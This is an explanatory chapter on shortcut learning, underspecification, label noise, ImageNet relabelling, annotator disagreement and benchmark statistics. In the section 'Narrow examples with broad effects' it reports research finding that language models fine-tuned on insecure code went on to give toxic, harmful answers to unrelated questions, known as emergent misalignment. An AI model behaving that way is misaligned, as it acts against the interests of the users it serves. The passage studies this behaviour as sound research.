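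A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sources combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone, 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It did better on the combined set because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2%). The AUC measures how often an X-ray with pneumonia is ranked above one without, and in about 73% of these pairs in the combined set, the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using any information about the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

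When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify its source, even without the token.

To test whether the networks used such clues, the researchers built five training groups of 20,000 patients. Every group had the same overall rate of pneumonia, but the division of cases between the two sources varied from group to group.

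| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on, but they did no better on X-rays from Indiana. The imbalance may have made them worse there, but this is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the margins of error around 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

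Building a model for a single hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with its colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

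A shortcut can also work in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A model that detects tubes could score well on archived X-rays anywhere, but it would miss patients in the emergency department who have not yet had treatment.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of early COVID-19 detector that several groups had reported as accurate. Their 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of journal figures and web images, and their 112,120 negative ones came from NIH. This was close to the worst case, because every systematic difference between the two sources matched the label perfectly. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system trained on such data can learn to recognise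 datasets instead of disease.

The models did well on new X-rays from these sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained models on the Valencia data, where both classes came from the same region, and saw a similar drop when they tested them on X-rays from the first sources. Simpler models did no better. Counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 didn't help either, which makes a mismatch between the labels an unlikely explanation.

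DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the X-ray that received the positive image's marker and fell for the other. The change was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

A test at a new hospital can miss shortcuts too. In both collections, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both, a model can use it and still pass the test. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease, although they inferred this share rather than measured it directly.

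### Equal scores, different models

In the mixed hospital data, the shortcut improved predictions. In other cases, the model doesn't need a shortcut. A clear photograph of a cat contains enough information to determine the label, so a model that relies on the cat and one that relies partly on the background may get the same test score.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random starting values of its parameters.

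They contrast this with cases where the best possible predictor for the training source has to use the shortcut. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things that the picture did not show, in which case ignoring the ink would have made the network less accurate. Models trained in the same way should all share this kind of fault, whereas underspecification makes them differ.

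Epidemic forecasting gives an example. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days the person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the first few weeks of data equally well, but the first implies that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies less than 5%.

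D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of a common network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation was more than twenty times as large, at 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely helped predict its score on the pixelated one.

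All the copies did badly on pixelated pictures, so they shared most of the loss in accuracy, and underspecification explains only the differences between them. The copies also did badly on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings, where they averaged 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of just 0.2 points.

The differences were larger in a test of language models. The researchers trained five copies of BERT, an early language model. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 separate times, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models were similarly accurate, with ratings that correlated with people's at 0.87 to 0.90. To test for gender associations, the researchers had each model rate how similar a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and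 to "a man is walking", and took the difference. Across professions, the correlation between this difference and the share of women in the job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model. The data allowed this shortcut, but the models relied on it to different degrees.

### Polar bears on grass

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests CLIP for shortcuts. CLIP is a family of models that learn to match pictures from the web with their captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a flamingo" and picking the best match.

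CounterAnimal is a test set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal. It includes only the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did best (7,174 "easy" photographs) and worst (5,926 "hard" photographs). That model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees.

These drops are partly due to the selection, since the researchers used that model's mistakes to choose the photographs. But other CLIP models, which were not used in the selection, also lost 9 to 24 percentage points. Networks trained on ImageNet labels mostly lost less. One network design lost 10 points when trained on ImageNet and 14 to 21 points as a CLIP model, depending on the training data.

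This does not make ImageNet networks more robust in general. *From What to How* (2025) tested models on misleading pictures that included 50 known quirks of ImageNet, and found CLIP more robust than simple classifiers. Designers build each test set around the shortcuts of particular models or data, so a model with different shortcuts tends to look more robust on it.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, question whether CounterAnimal measures reliance on backgrounds. They hid parts of each photograph from a CLIP model to find which parts its answer depended on. By this measure, the background accounted for 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% on hard ones. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The hard photographs also differed from the easy ones in other ways, such as the animals' poses.

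Their own experiment, however, suggests that backgrounds matter a great deal. When they used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 settings, CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 percentage points. It barely fell for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Flaws in the edited images could account for part of the drop.

The two results may be compatible. If a model misses a cat because there is no sofa, hiding parts of the picture cannot show that the sofa's absence caused the error. The error may then seem to come from the cat's resemblance to another animal. A count of errors attributed to the background could therefore understate how much the model depends on the background.

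### Narrow examples with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on examples in which the assistant's answers contained code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the models wrote insecure code, as trained, but also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

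The training examples specified how the model should respond to requests for code, but not to anything else. They fit the rule "write insecure code" and also the rule "act against the user's interests". If both rules give the same answer to every training example, the loss is the same for both, and they differ only on requests that the examples leave out, such as a request for medical advice.

Two comparisons support this reading. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code is not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not produce it either when the examples presented the code as educational. The assistant in those examples still wrote insecure code, but doing so no longer suggested bad intentions towards the user.

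*Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the effect as erosion of the model's earlier safety training. That may explain where the harmful answers come from, since safety training suppresses behaviour that a model could already produce. It does not by itself explain why an educational purpose prevents the effect. The comparisons also do not show why the model learned the broad rule rather than the narrow one.

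### Shortcuts without labels

A model can also learn an unintended correlation when it trains without human labels, as BERT mostly did by predicting hidden words. CLIP learns from captions that people wrote for other reasons. A caption that says "polar bear" usually comes with a picture that includes snow, so CLIP can learn to associate the phrase with snow.

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in social science. Researchers often use a model trained without labels to turn documents into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, and then treat the distance between two embeddings as a measure of something like novelty. But an embedding also reflects topic, style and author, and nothing in unlabelled text separates these from novelty.

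Suppose one part of each embedding describes a paper's contribution and has length 1, and another part describes its topic and has length 3. Two papers share a topic, but their contributions have nothing in common. Cosine similarity is a standard measure that equals 1 for embeddings pointing in the same direction. For these two papers it is (0 + 9)/(1 + 9) = 0.9, so the second paper looks unoriginal because of its topic.

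### Whether more data is the cure

Adding data weakens a shortcut only if the new examples are varied enough that the shortcut fails on more of them. In the sofa example, another 9,000 photographs from the same customers would leave the sofa detector's accuracy at about 95%. Adding 1,000 photographs instead, evenly divided between cats and no cats and with sofas in half of each group, would reduce its accuracy to 72.5% on the enlarged collection.

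The evidence from CLIP fits this. Two of the datasets in Wang and colleagues' study, LAION400M and LAION2B, contain roughly 400 million and 2 billion captioned pictures from the web. DataComp1B has about 1.4 billion, filtered more strictly for quality.

| Training data | Drop on CounterAnimal, medium model | Drop, large model |
|---|---|---|
| LAION400M | 20.9 points | 17.6 points |
| LAION2B | 20.0 points | 16.0 points |
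| DataComp1B | 16.1 points | 9.4 points |

Five times as much data of the same kind reduced the drop by less than 2 points. The filtered set did better than LAION2B even though it had fewer pictures. Larger models also had smaller drops on the same data, and *From What to How* found that larger CLIP models resist misleading pictures better. That study still identified more than 220 failures, including misleading correlations and confusion over words such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

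D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network that was first trained on about 300 million images. It scored 55.5% on the pixelated images, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. However, 30 versions of the larger network scored nearly the same on ordinary images but still differed noticeably on some of the altered ones.

Combining sources can even create a shortcut. Recognising the hospital doesn't help a network trained only on NIH X-rays predict the label, because all its training images come from the same place. Adding the Mount Sinai images made the hospital informative. The network trained on both sources still had the highest AUC in Indiana, 0.815 compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on one source, though the margins of error are wide. The extra data may have improved the network while making its AUC on images from the training hospitals much too optimistic.

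Careful data collection seems to reduce shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked several COVID-19 X-ray collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found these differences in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. However, the check covered only sharpness and contrast, and one of the three collections was part of the Valencia data, in which DeGrave and colleagues found other shortcuts.

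If every cat picture showed a sofa and no other picture did, no amount of similar data would teach the network to distinguish cats from sofas. Preventing it from using sofas would also prevent it from using anything else that distinguishes the two groups of pictures, including the cats. The company's real collection is easier to fix. Adding 450 pictures of cats without sofas and 450 of sofas without cats would reduce the sofa detector's accuracy on the training data to exactly 50%. But someone first has to suspect that the network is detecting sofas, and nobody at Mount Sinai had suspected the inverted colours.

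## When the category itself is unclear

Many labels are wrong, and for some examples people cannot agree on the correct label. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose treating every label as a measurement, as survey researchers treat questionnaire answers. Someone who watched three hours of television a day last week may report two hours on one occasion and four on another. Both answers are evidence about the true figure, but they also depend on memory and attention. Similarly, an annotator's label of "cat" is imperfect evidence about a photograph.

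Engineers often use "noise" for every imperfection in the labels, but the word covers three different problems. *Random label errors*, such as slips of the mouse, do not depend on the features of the example. *Systematic label errors* tend in the same direction for a recognisable kind of example, as when annotators label every kayak a canoe. The third problem is a category with no settled boundary, where two careful people can disagree about whether a toy gun is a gun without either making a mistake.

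### Random errors mostly cancel

Suppose an annotator answers a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability e, whatever the picture shows. Take a group of pictures that look the same to the model, and let p be the share that really show a cat. A picture gets the label "cat" if it shows one and the annotator is right, or if it shows none and the annotator is wrong. The observed share of "cat" labels is therefore

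p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 0.7 and e = 0.1, the best predictor now outputs 0.66 instead of 0.7, and the majority answer is still "cat". The majority answer stays the same for any p as long as e is below one half, because the formula only shrinks the distance from 0.5, by the factor 1 − 2e (here, from 0.20 to 0.16).

A smaller distance is harder to detect, so finding the majority answer with the same reliability takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many for e = 0.1 and about 6 times for e = 0.3. A project can collect these extra labels. Engineers who know e can also solve the formula for p, which gives (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.7.

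Random error still causes problems. With e = 0.1, the observed share cannot rise above 0.9 even for pictures that certainly show a cat, so a program that answers "cat" only when its output exceeds 0.9 would never answer "cat". A large network can also memorise the wrong labels instead of averaging over them. Annotators make more mistakes on blurred pictures than on sharp ones, so e is rarely the same for all pictures. The majority answer is still correct in that case, provided the error rate stays below one half for every kind of picture.

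### Systematic errors do not

Suppose the company's 10,000 training pictures include 200 of hairless cats, and the annotators, who do not know the breed, label 80% of these "no cat". All the other labels are right. Only 160 labels (1.6%) are wrong, compared with about 1,000 in a collection of the same size with 10% random error. Yet the model learns the wrong answer for hairless cats, because only 20% of their pictures are labelled "cat".

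Collecting more pictures does not help. With 100 pictures of hairless cats, the share labelled "cat" would be 0.20, give or take 0.04. With 10,000, the margin would shrink to 0.004, but the share would still be wrong. Asking five annotators about each picture and taking the majority makes the labels less accurate, since the vote would be wrong 94% of the time.

The same annotators usually label the test data. A model that recognises every hairless cat would score 20% on those pictures, and a model that recognises none would score 80%. Engineers who choose by test score would choose the wrong model.

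### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet, the collection that AlexNet learned from, has all of these problems. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how ImageNet's makers collected the labels. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning, and gathered pictures from the web for each category. Crowd workers then saw a picture, a proposed label and a definition, and said only whether the object was present, without seeing any alternative labels. The label therefore often reflects the search query that found the picture, whatever else is in it. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" contains objects from at least 11 other ImageNet categories, including a keyboard, a printer and a desk.

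This procedure also produced systematic errors. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but people also use the name for small wild cats, and the category contains many tigers. When Kisel and colleagues ran a CLIP model on the training pictures labelled "tiger cat", it classified 23.8% as tigers, 57.2% as tabby cats and 6.9% as tiger cats. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the pictures in that category show sunglasses, which also have their own category. Most training pictures labelled "canoe" show canoes, but all the pictures with that label in the validation set (the 50,000 pictures that researchers normally use for testing) show kayaks.

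### Fifty thousand pictures, labelled again

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set. Their annotators drew boxes around the noticeable objects in each picture and recorded all the categories, out of 1,000, that applied.

| What the new annotation found | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, which matches the original | 28,685 | 57.4% |
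| Several valid labels, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One valid label, and the original is wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid labels, and the original is wrong | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No object from any listed category | 1,886 | 3.8% |

About 12% of the original labels are wrong, counting the 3.8% of pictures with no listed object. Several labels are valid for 33.3% of the pictures, and the original label is usually one of them. But a model that predicts "keyboard" for the picture of the computer mouse is marked wrong, even though that label is also valid. Only 57.4% of the pictures suit a test that allows a single answer.

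Volkov and colleagues had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, because earlier audits had described ImageNet's problems. They trained seven annotators, gave them related categories in groups, and had them study the pictures in each category before labelling any. Questions still kept coming up that the guidelines did not answer, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror is a face. The team settled such cases by giving the object its ordinary label and adding a tag, "rendition" for toys, drawings and other likenesses or "reflection" for mirrors and water. Every picture in the triceratops category, for example, is a rendition. The tags let researchers who use the data decide whether a toy counts.

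The team also had to change its rule for which objects to label. At first, annotators were asked to mark every visible object. They zoomed in and found socks and car wheels a few dozen pixels wide, which they could recognise only from the surroundings, so the labels came to depend on how hard each person looked. The revised rule covers only objects that stand out on first viewing. Such choices affect the measured share of pictures with several valid labels. Four earlier audits put it between 11.0% and 21.6%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their own higher figure to having started by labelling every visible object.

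The team also changed category definitions, because it preferred renaming a category to discarding its pictures. WordNet's "ear, spike, capitulum" means a spike of grain, but most of the pictures show corn. Most of these labels are wrong under the WordNet definition but right under one written to fit the pictures. The error rate of a set of labels therefore depends partly on the definitions that the auditors choose.

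Comparisons between audits confirm this. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the new annotation with a 2020 relabelling of the same pictures. If pictures the annotators were unsure about are left out, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong by the new annotation and 15.7% by the older one. For 14% of the pictures, the two disagree about whether the original label is right, and this share is larger than the new error rate. Kisel and colleagues found similar disagreement among the earlier audits. More than one audit had covered 57.2% of the validation set, but the audits gave matching labels for only 33% of it.

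### What people and AI models each caught

One AI model proposed boxes for the annotators, and a CLIP model listed the 20 most likely categories, which helped them notice objects they would have overlooked. Volkov and colleagues switched to stronger models that handle both text and images for a second round of checks, which was still under way when they published. An earlier trial had persuaded them to switch. On difficult pictures where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, the annotators accepted the model's answer about half the time, either as a correction or as an additional label, and the model was wrong in the rest.

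People could also look for evidence outside the picture. One photo of a snake was labelled "Saharan horned viper", a species that non-experts can hardly tell from the American sidewinder. A reverse image search led to the photographer, a wildlife biologist in Utah, so the label was changed to "sidewinder".

The new labels may also contain systematic errors. All the annotators have a European background, and none is an expert on the many animal species in the collection. They worked from one shared table of definitions, so a mistake in the table affects every picture in the category. The models' suggestions may also have influenced the annotators. Adding more annotators of the same kind would not solve these problems. Volkov and colleagues cite a study of fine-grained categories in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels.

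### How the scores moved

All ten models in the comparison scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, partly because any valid label now counts as correct. GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6% and the open model Qwen3-VL from 71.0% to 77.0%. EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's own labels and had the highest score, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%.

Systematic labelling errors would produce this pattern. ImageNet's makers collected the training and validation labels in much the same way, so a model can learn mistakes from the training labels that also appear in the validation labels. Given the published accuracies, EVA-02 must have repeated the wrong original label on at least 1,370, or about a third, of the 4,150 pictures that contain a listed object but were originally mislabelled. If the wrong labels had been picked at random from 1,000 categories, it would have matched about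 four of them. These answers counted as correct under the original labels and count as wrong under the new ones, which cancels nearly everything EVA-02 gained elsewhere. The new annotation may be mistaken about some of them. An earlier, partial re-annotation by the same group had also changed the ranking of models.

Wrong labels are especially common among the pictures that models appear to misclassify most often. Guo ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet and found 1,892 validation pictures that all of them got wrong. The new annotation is clear for 1,833 of these, and in 61% of those the original label is wrong. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

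### Toxic to whom?

Two careful readers can disagree about whether a comment is toxic. One finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and the other does not, and each might give the same answer a month later. Studying the comment for longer would not make them agree. Whether a snake is a sidewinder, by contrast, is a matter of fact, and people who know more about snakes tend to agree on it.

Chew and colleagues extend their measurement model to cover both cases. Where there is one right answer, they describe the label that a given annotator gives a given example by the sum

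true answer + difficulty of the example + habits of the annotator + lapse of the moment

The sum is a score, and a squeezing function like the one in the cat classifier turns it into the probability of a correct label. For a category such as "toxic", they replace the true answer with

shared reading of the example + this annotator's own reading

The same comment can then have different correct labels for different people, and each of them can still make mistakes by their own standard.

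A single label per annotator cannot separate these terms. Chew and colleagues therefore used the VariErr dataset. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down a reason for each decision. Two months later the same four annotators judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had given them.

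A typical annotator's label differed from the consensus about 18% of the time. The typical annotator later judged their own label wrong only about 7% of the time, though with just four people, the data fit any rate from 2% to 21%. Many of the supposed errors were therefore labels that the annotators still stood by. Disagreement with the consensus rose from about 6% on clear sentences to about 35% on ambiguous ones. Part of that increase results from the method, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous sentences. The annotators were slightly less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones.

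Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between people explain the disagreement better than a single truth with errors around it. Their data support a weaker version of this claim. Of the variation in whether one person accepted another's label, 49% came from how strict the judge was and 40% from the sentences. Only 10% came from particular pairs of people who tended to see things alike, the closest thing in the data to a shared reading. A strict judge may just have high standards. The task was about logic, and opinions about toxicity could well differ more.

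Annotators can agree fully on labels that don't capture toxicity, just as any group of people would agree that the pictures in the "sunglass" category show sunglasses. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. Li and colleagues adapt several checks of it from psychology to measures of text. A toxicity score should agree with other evidence of toxicity, should not depend on the writer's dialect or topic, and should separate comments that experts consider clearly toxic from those they consider clearly non-toxic. Li and colleagues also report that critics have found measures of toxicity confounded with dialect. If annotators all mistake an unfamiliar dialect for hostility, they will agree with one another, and a vote among them will not reveal the systematic error.

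Li and colleagues advise researchers to write down what a concept excludes and collect borderline examples before building a measure of it. The ImageNet team found borderline examples such as toy guns and mirrors only after the work had begun.

### Can experts agree on good research?

Judging research proposals is harder still, because the outcome may not be known for years. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

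Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, colleagues from the other discussion pair shared that preference 53% of the time, little better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for judgments the researcher felt strongly confident about but 49% for all judgments, so discussion helped only in combination with confidence. Counting only confident judgments where the two scores differed by at least two points raised agreement further, to around 80%.

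The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that passed these filters. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts match its labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60%, narrowly above chance, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at a low one.

Errors in the labels may explain only a small part of the models' low scores. Suppose that each pair has a right answer, and that the labels and the outside experts are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. They would agree 77% of the time if each were right about 87% of the time, so the error rate e is about 0.13. The formula for random error also applies to accuracy, and solving (1 − 2e)a + e = 0.60 gives a true accuracy a of about 64% for the best model. On these assumptions, random error lowers the best model's score by only a few points, and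 the gap between the model and the experts is about 23 points rather than the measured 17.

It is doubtful that every pair has a right answer. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the reasons for disagreement. Misreading accounted for 17%, ignorance of earlier work for 9% and confusing text for 6%. A conversation can fix these problems. But 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. More evidence could eventually settle the disagreements about expectations, but not those about how much novelty should count.

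Two other tests define "research taste" differently. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. *TasteVal* (2026) compares models' taste in experimental work with that of human experts. A model could be good at choosing the next experiment but poor at predicting which proposals experts like, and calling both abilities "taste" hides this difference.

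### Average the disagreement, or keep it?

Suppose five people read a comment, and three of them call it toxic. One view is that their disagreement is error around a single truth. On this view, engineers should take the majority answer, label the comment toxic and train with the usual loss. They should spend any spare money on clearer instructions and better-trained annotators. This view is strongest when people come to agree once they know more, as with the snake. Keeping every answer in that case would teach the model to assign some probability to a sidewinder being a Saharan viper.

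The other position is that the three-to-two split is information. A majority vote gives this comment the same label as one that all five people called toxic. Engineers can instead train on the share of annotators who chose each answer. Under cross-entropy, the best output for this comment is then 0.6, whereas training on the majority label would push the output towards 1. The difference matters most when the minority is always the same people. If a fifth of readers belong to a group that a certain phrase insults, and only they recognise the insult, the majority label is "not toxic". An output of 0.2 shows that some readers object but does not identify them. To capture who objects, engineers have to record which annotator gave each answer and train the model to predict the answers of different people or groups separately.

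Keeping the disagreement between annotators also keeps their mistakes. A researcher who misread a proposal does not have a distinct point of view about it, and a share of 0.6 could come from three careful readers and two tired ones. Five annotators also do not represent the public. Chew and colleagues warn that even stable differences between annotators may come from a shared rule of thumb or from unequal expertise, so stability alone does not show that both views are reasonable.

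The choice also affects testing. If a test checks only whether the output is above one half, a model that outputs 0.6 for the comment and one that outputs 0.99 both match the majority label. Testers who want to preserve the disagreement have to compare the output with the share of annotators who chose that label.

Neither position suits every category, and the ImageNet team in effect used both, settling on one definition for each category and then allowing a picture to have several labels. Chew and colleagues recommend that projects have some examples labelled twice by the same people and record who gave each label. Annotators who contradict themselves are making random errors, and averaging will remove most of them. If annotators repeat their own answers but disagree with one another, more votes will not settle the matter, and somebody has to decide whose reading the model should learn.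 A forum that can only delete a comment or leave it up still needs a single rule. If its model outputs the share of readers a comment would offend, such as 0.6, the owners can choose the share at which to delete comments, whereas training on majority labels fixes that threshold at half.

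## How benchmarks direct optimisation

Labelled examples can guide a whole research field as well as a single model. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test examples and a scoring rule that people use to compare models. During training, gradient steps change a model's parameters to lower its loss. Researchers competing on a benchmark do something similar by hand when they change a model's design, data or training procedure and keep only the changes that raise its score.

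Most benchmarks use the *holdout method*, in which everyone uses the same fixed split of the data into training and test sets. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, whose book on benchmarks appeared in 2025, says that researchers may do anything with the training set, and that performance on the test set determines the ranking.

Suppose the company with the cat detector released its photographs as a benchmark. A student could then test an odd idea without a theory to justify it or a job at the company. The student's score would be comparable with everyone else's because every model is tested on the same photographs. If the idea was bad, the student would probably learn that from the score the same afternoon.

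### From speech contests to ImageNet

Benchmarking spread because a funder had stopped believing researchers' promises. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of a visual system. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) uses this episode to show how far ambitions exceeded results in work funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. By the mid-1980s, many agencies hesitated to fund artificial intelligence.

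DARPA responded with a speech recognition programme that began in 1986. According to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter that Hardt co-wrote, its manager, Charles Wayne, had a government standards institute create shared recordings and judged the programme by its scores on them. One resulting dataset, TIMIT, came out on CD-ROM in 1988, already split into training and test parts. It has about five hours of speech from 630 people, who read ten sentences each. The computational linguist Kenneth Church later called Wayne's approach "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Church recalled that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour.

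Researchers also have less reason to work on whatever a benchmark leaves out. In the speech benchmark TIMIT, 70% of the speakers were men, 92% were white, and most worked for Texas Instruments. A team could reach a high score without improving speech recognition for people outside these groups.

The Message Understanding Conferences, a series of text-processing contests that began in 1987, had teams run their programs on the same naval messages. That same year, David Aha, a doctoral student in California, started an online collection of datasets that let researchers compare new methods with earlier results. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, followed in 1998 with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In February 1999, error rates on its leaderboard ranged from 12% for a simple linear model down to 0.7%.

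In the original data for MNIST, census employees had written the training digits and high school students the test digits. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups, so the benchmark rewarded models for learning digits but not for coping with new kinds of writers. Digit benchmarks also affected which methods researchers pursued. Other methods matched neural networks on them, which was one reason interest in neural networks faded in the 1990s. The advantage of neural networks became clear only on larger benchmarks such as ImageNet.

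The Netflix Prize shows how a public score can settle which method works better. From 2006 to 2009, 5,169 teams competed for $1 million by predicting the ratings that subscribers gave to films. Researchers had proposed a technique called matrix factorisation for search in 1990 and for film recommendations in 1998, but nobody had shown that it beat the usual method. The contest's leaderboard showed this publicly on credible data, and the technique became famous.

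The ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017. Its 1,000 categories included 118 breeds of dog, so a team could raise its score considerably by making its program better at telling spaniel breeds apart. Few people needed a program for that, but the winning designs from AlexNet onward also worked on pictures outside the contest.

### How many examples a comparison needs

A test score is an estimate, and small tests give rough ones. If a model is right on a share p of all the examples the source could produce, its score on n random examples varies around p with a standard error of

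√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error of a benchmark score is 1.3 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 0.4 points for 10,000. Scores usually fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a model with a true accuracy of 80% may well score 78% or 82% on 1,000 examples.

When two models take the same test, the examples that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference between them. Let d be the share of examples on which exactly one of them is right. The standard error of the difference is then about √(d/n), and a true difference of δ equals two standard errors when

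n = 4d/δ²

At that size, the better model gets the higher score about 98% of the time. Two models with 80% accuracy and unrelated mistakes have d = 0.32. Real models tend to fail on the same examples, which makes d smaller.

| True difference | Examples needed, unrelated mistakes (d = 0.32) | Examples needed, similar mistakes (d = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 512 | 160 |
| 2 points | 3,200 | 1,000 |
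| 1 point | 12,800 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 points | 51,200 | 16,000 |

Detecting half the difference between two models takes four times as many test examples. Leaderboards often rank models on differences of tenths of a point, and *Datasets* warns that researchers rarely run the statistical tests that would justify such rankings.

Labels cost money, so a benchmark's makers also have to decide how to spend their budget. They usually collect several labels for each test example and take the majority. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that if the aim is to find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers and the budget is large enough, collecting one label for each of more examples works best.

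Suppose a benchmark's budget covers 3,000 labels, each right with probability q = 0.8, and the better model leads by 2 points. Random label errors multiply the measured lead by 2q − 1, which reduces it to 1.2 points. Taking the majority of three labels per example raises the probability of a correct label to 3q² − 2q³ = 0.896 and the measured lead to 1.6 points, but the budget then covers only 1,000 examples. If the models disagree on 10% of examples (d = 0.10), the standard error is 0.58 points with 3,000 examples and 1 point with 1,000. The better model then scores higher about 98% of the time with single labels and about 94% of the time with majority labels.

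The same holds for any q above one half. Going from one label per example to three multiplies the measured lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5, while using three times as many examples divides the standard error by √3, or about 1.73. This comparison is only the intuition. The full proof covers large budgets, and a search of more than four billion combinations of settings found no exception for small ones.

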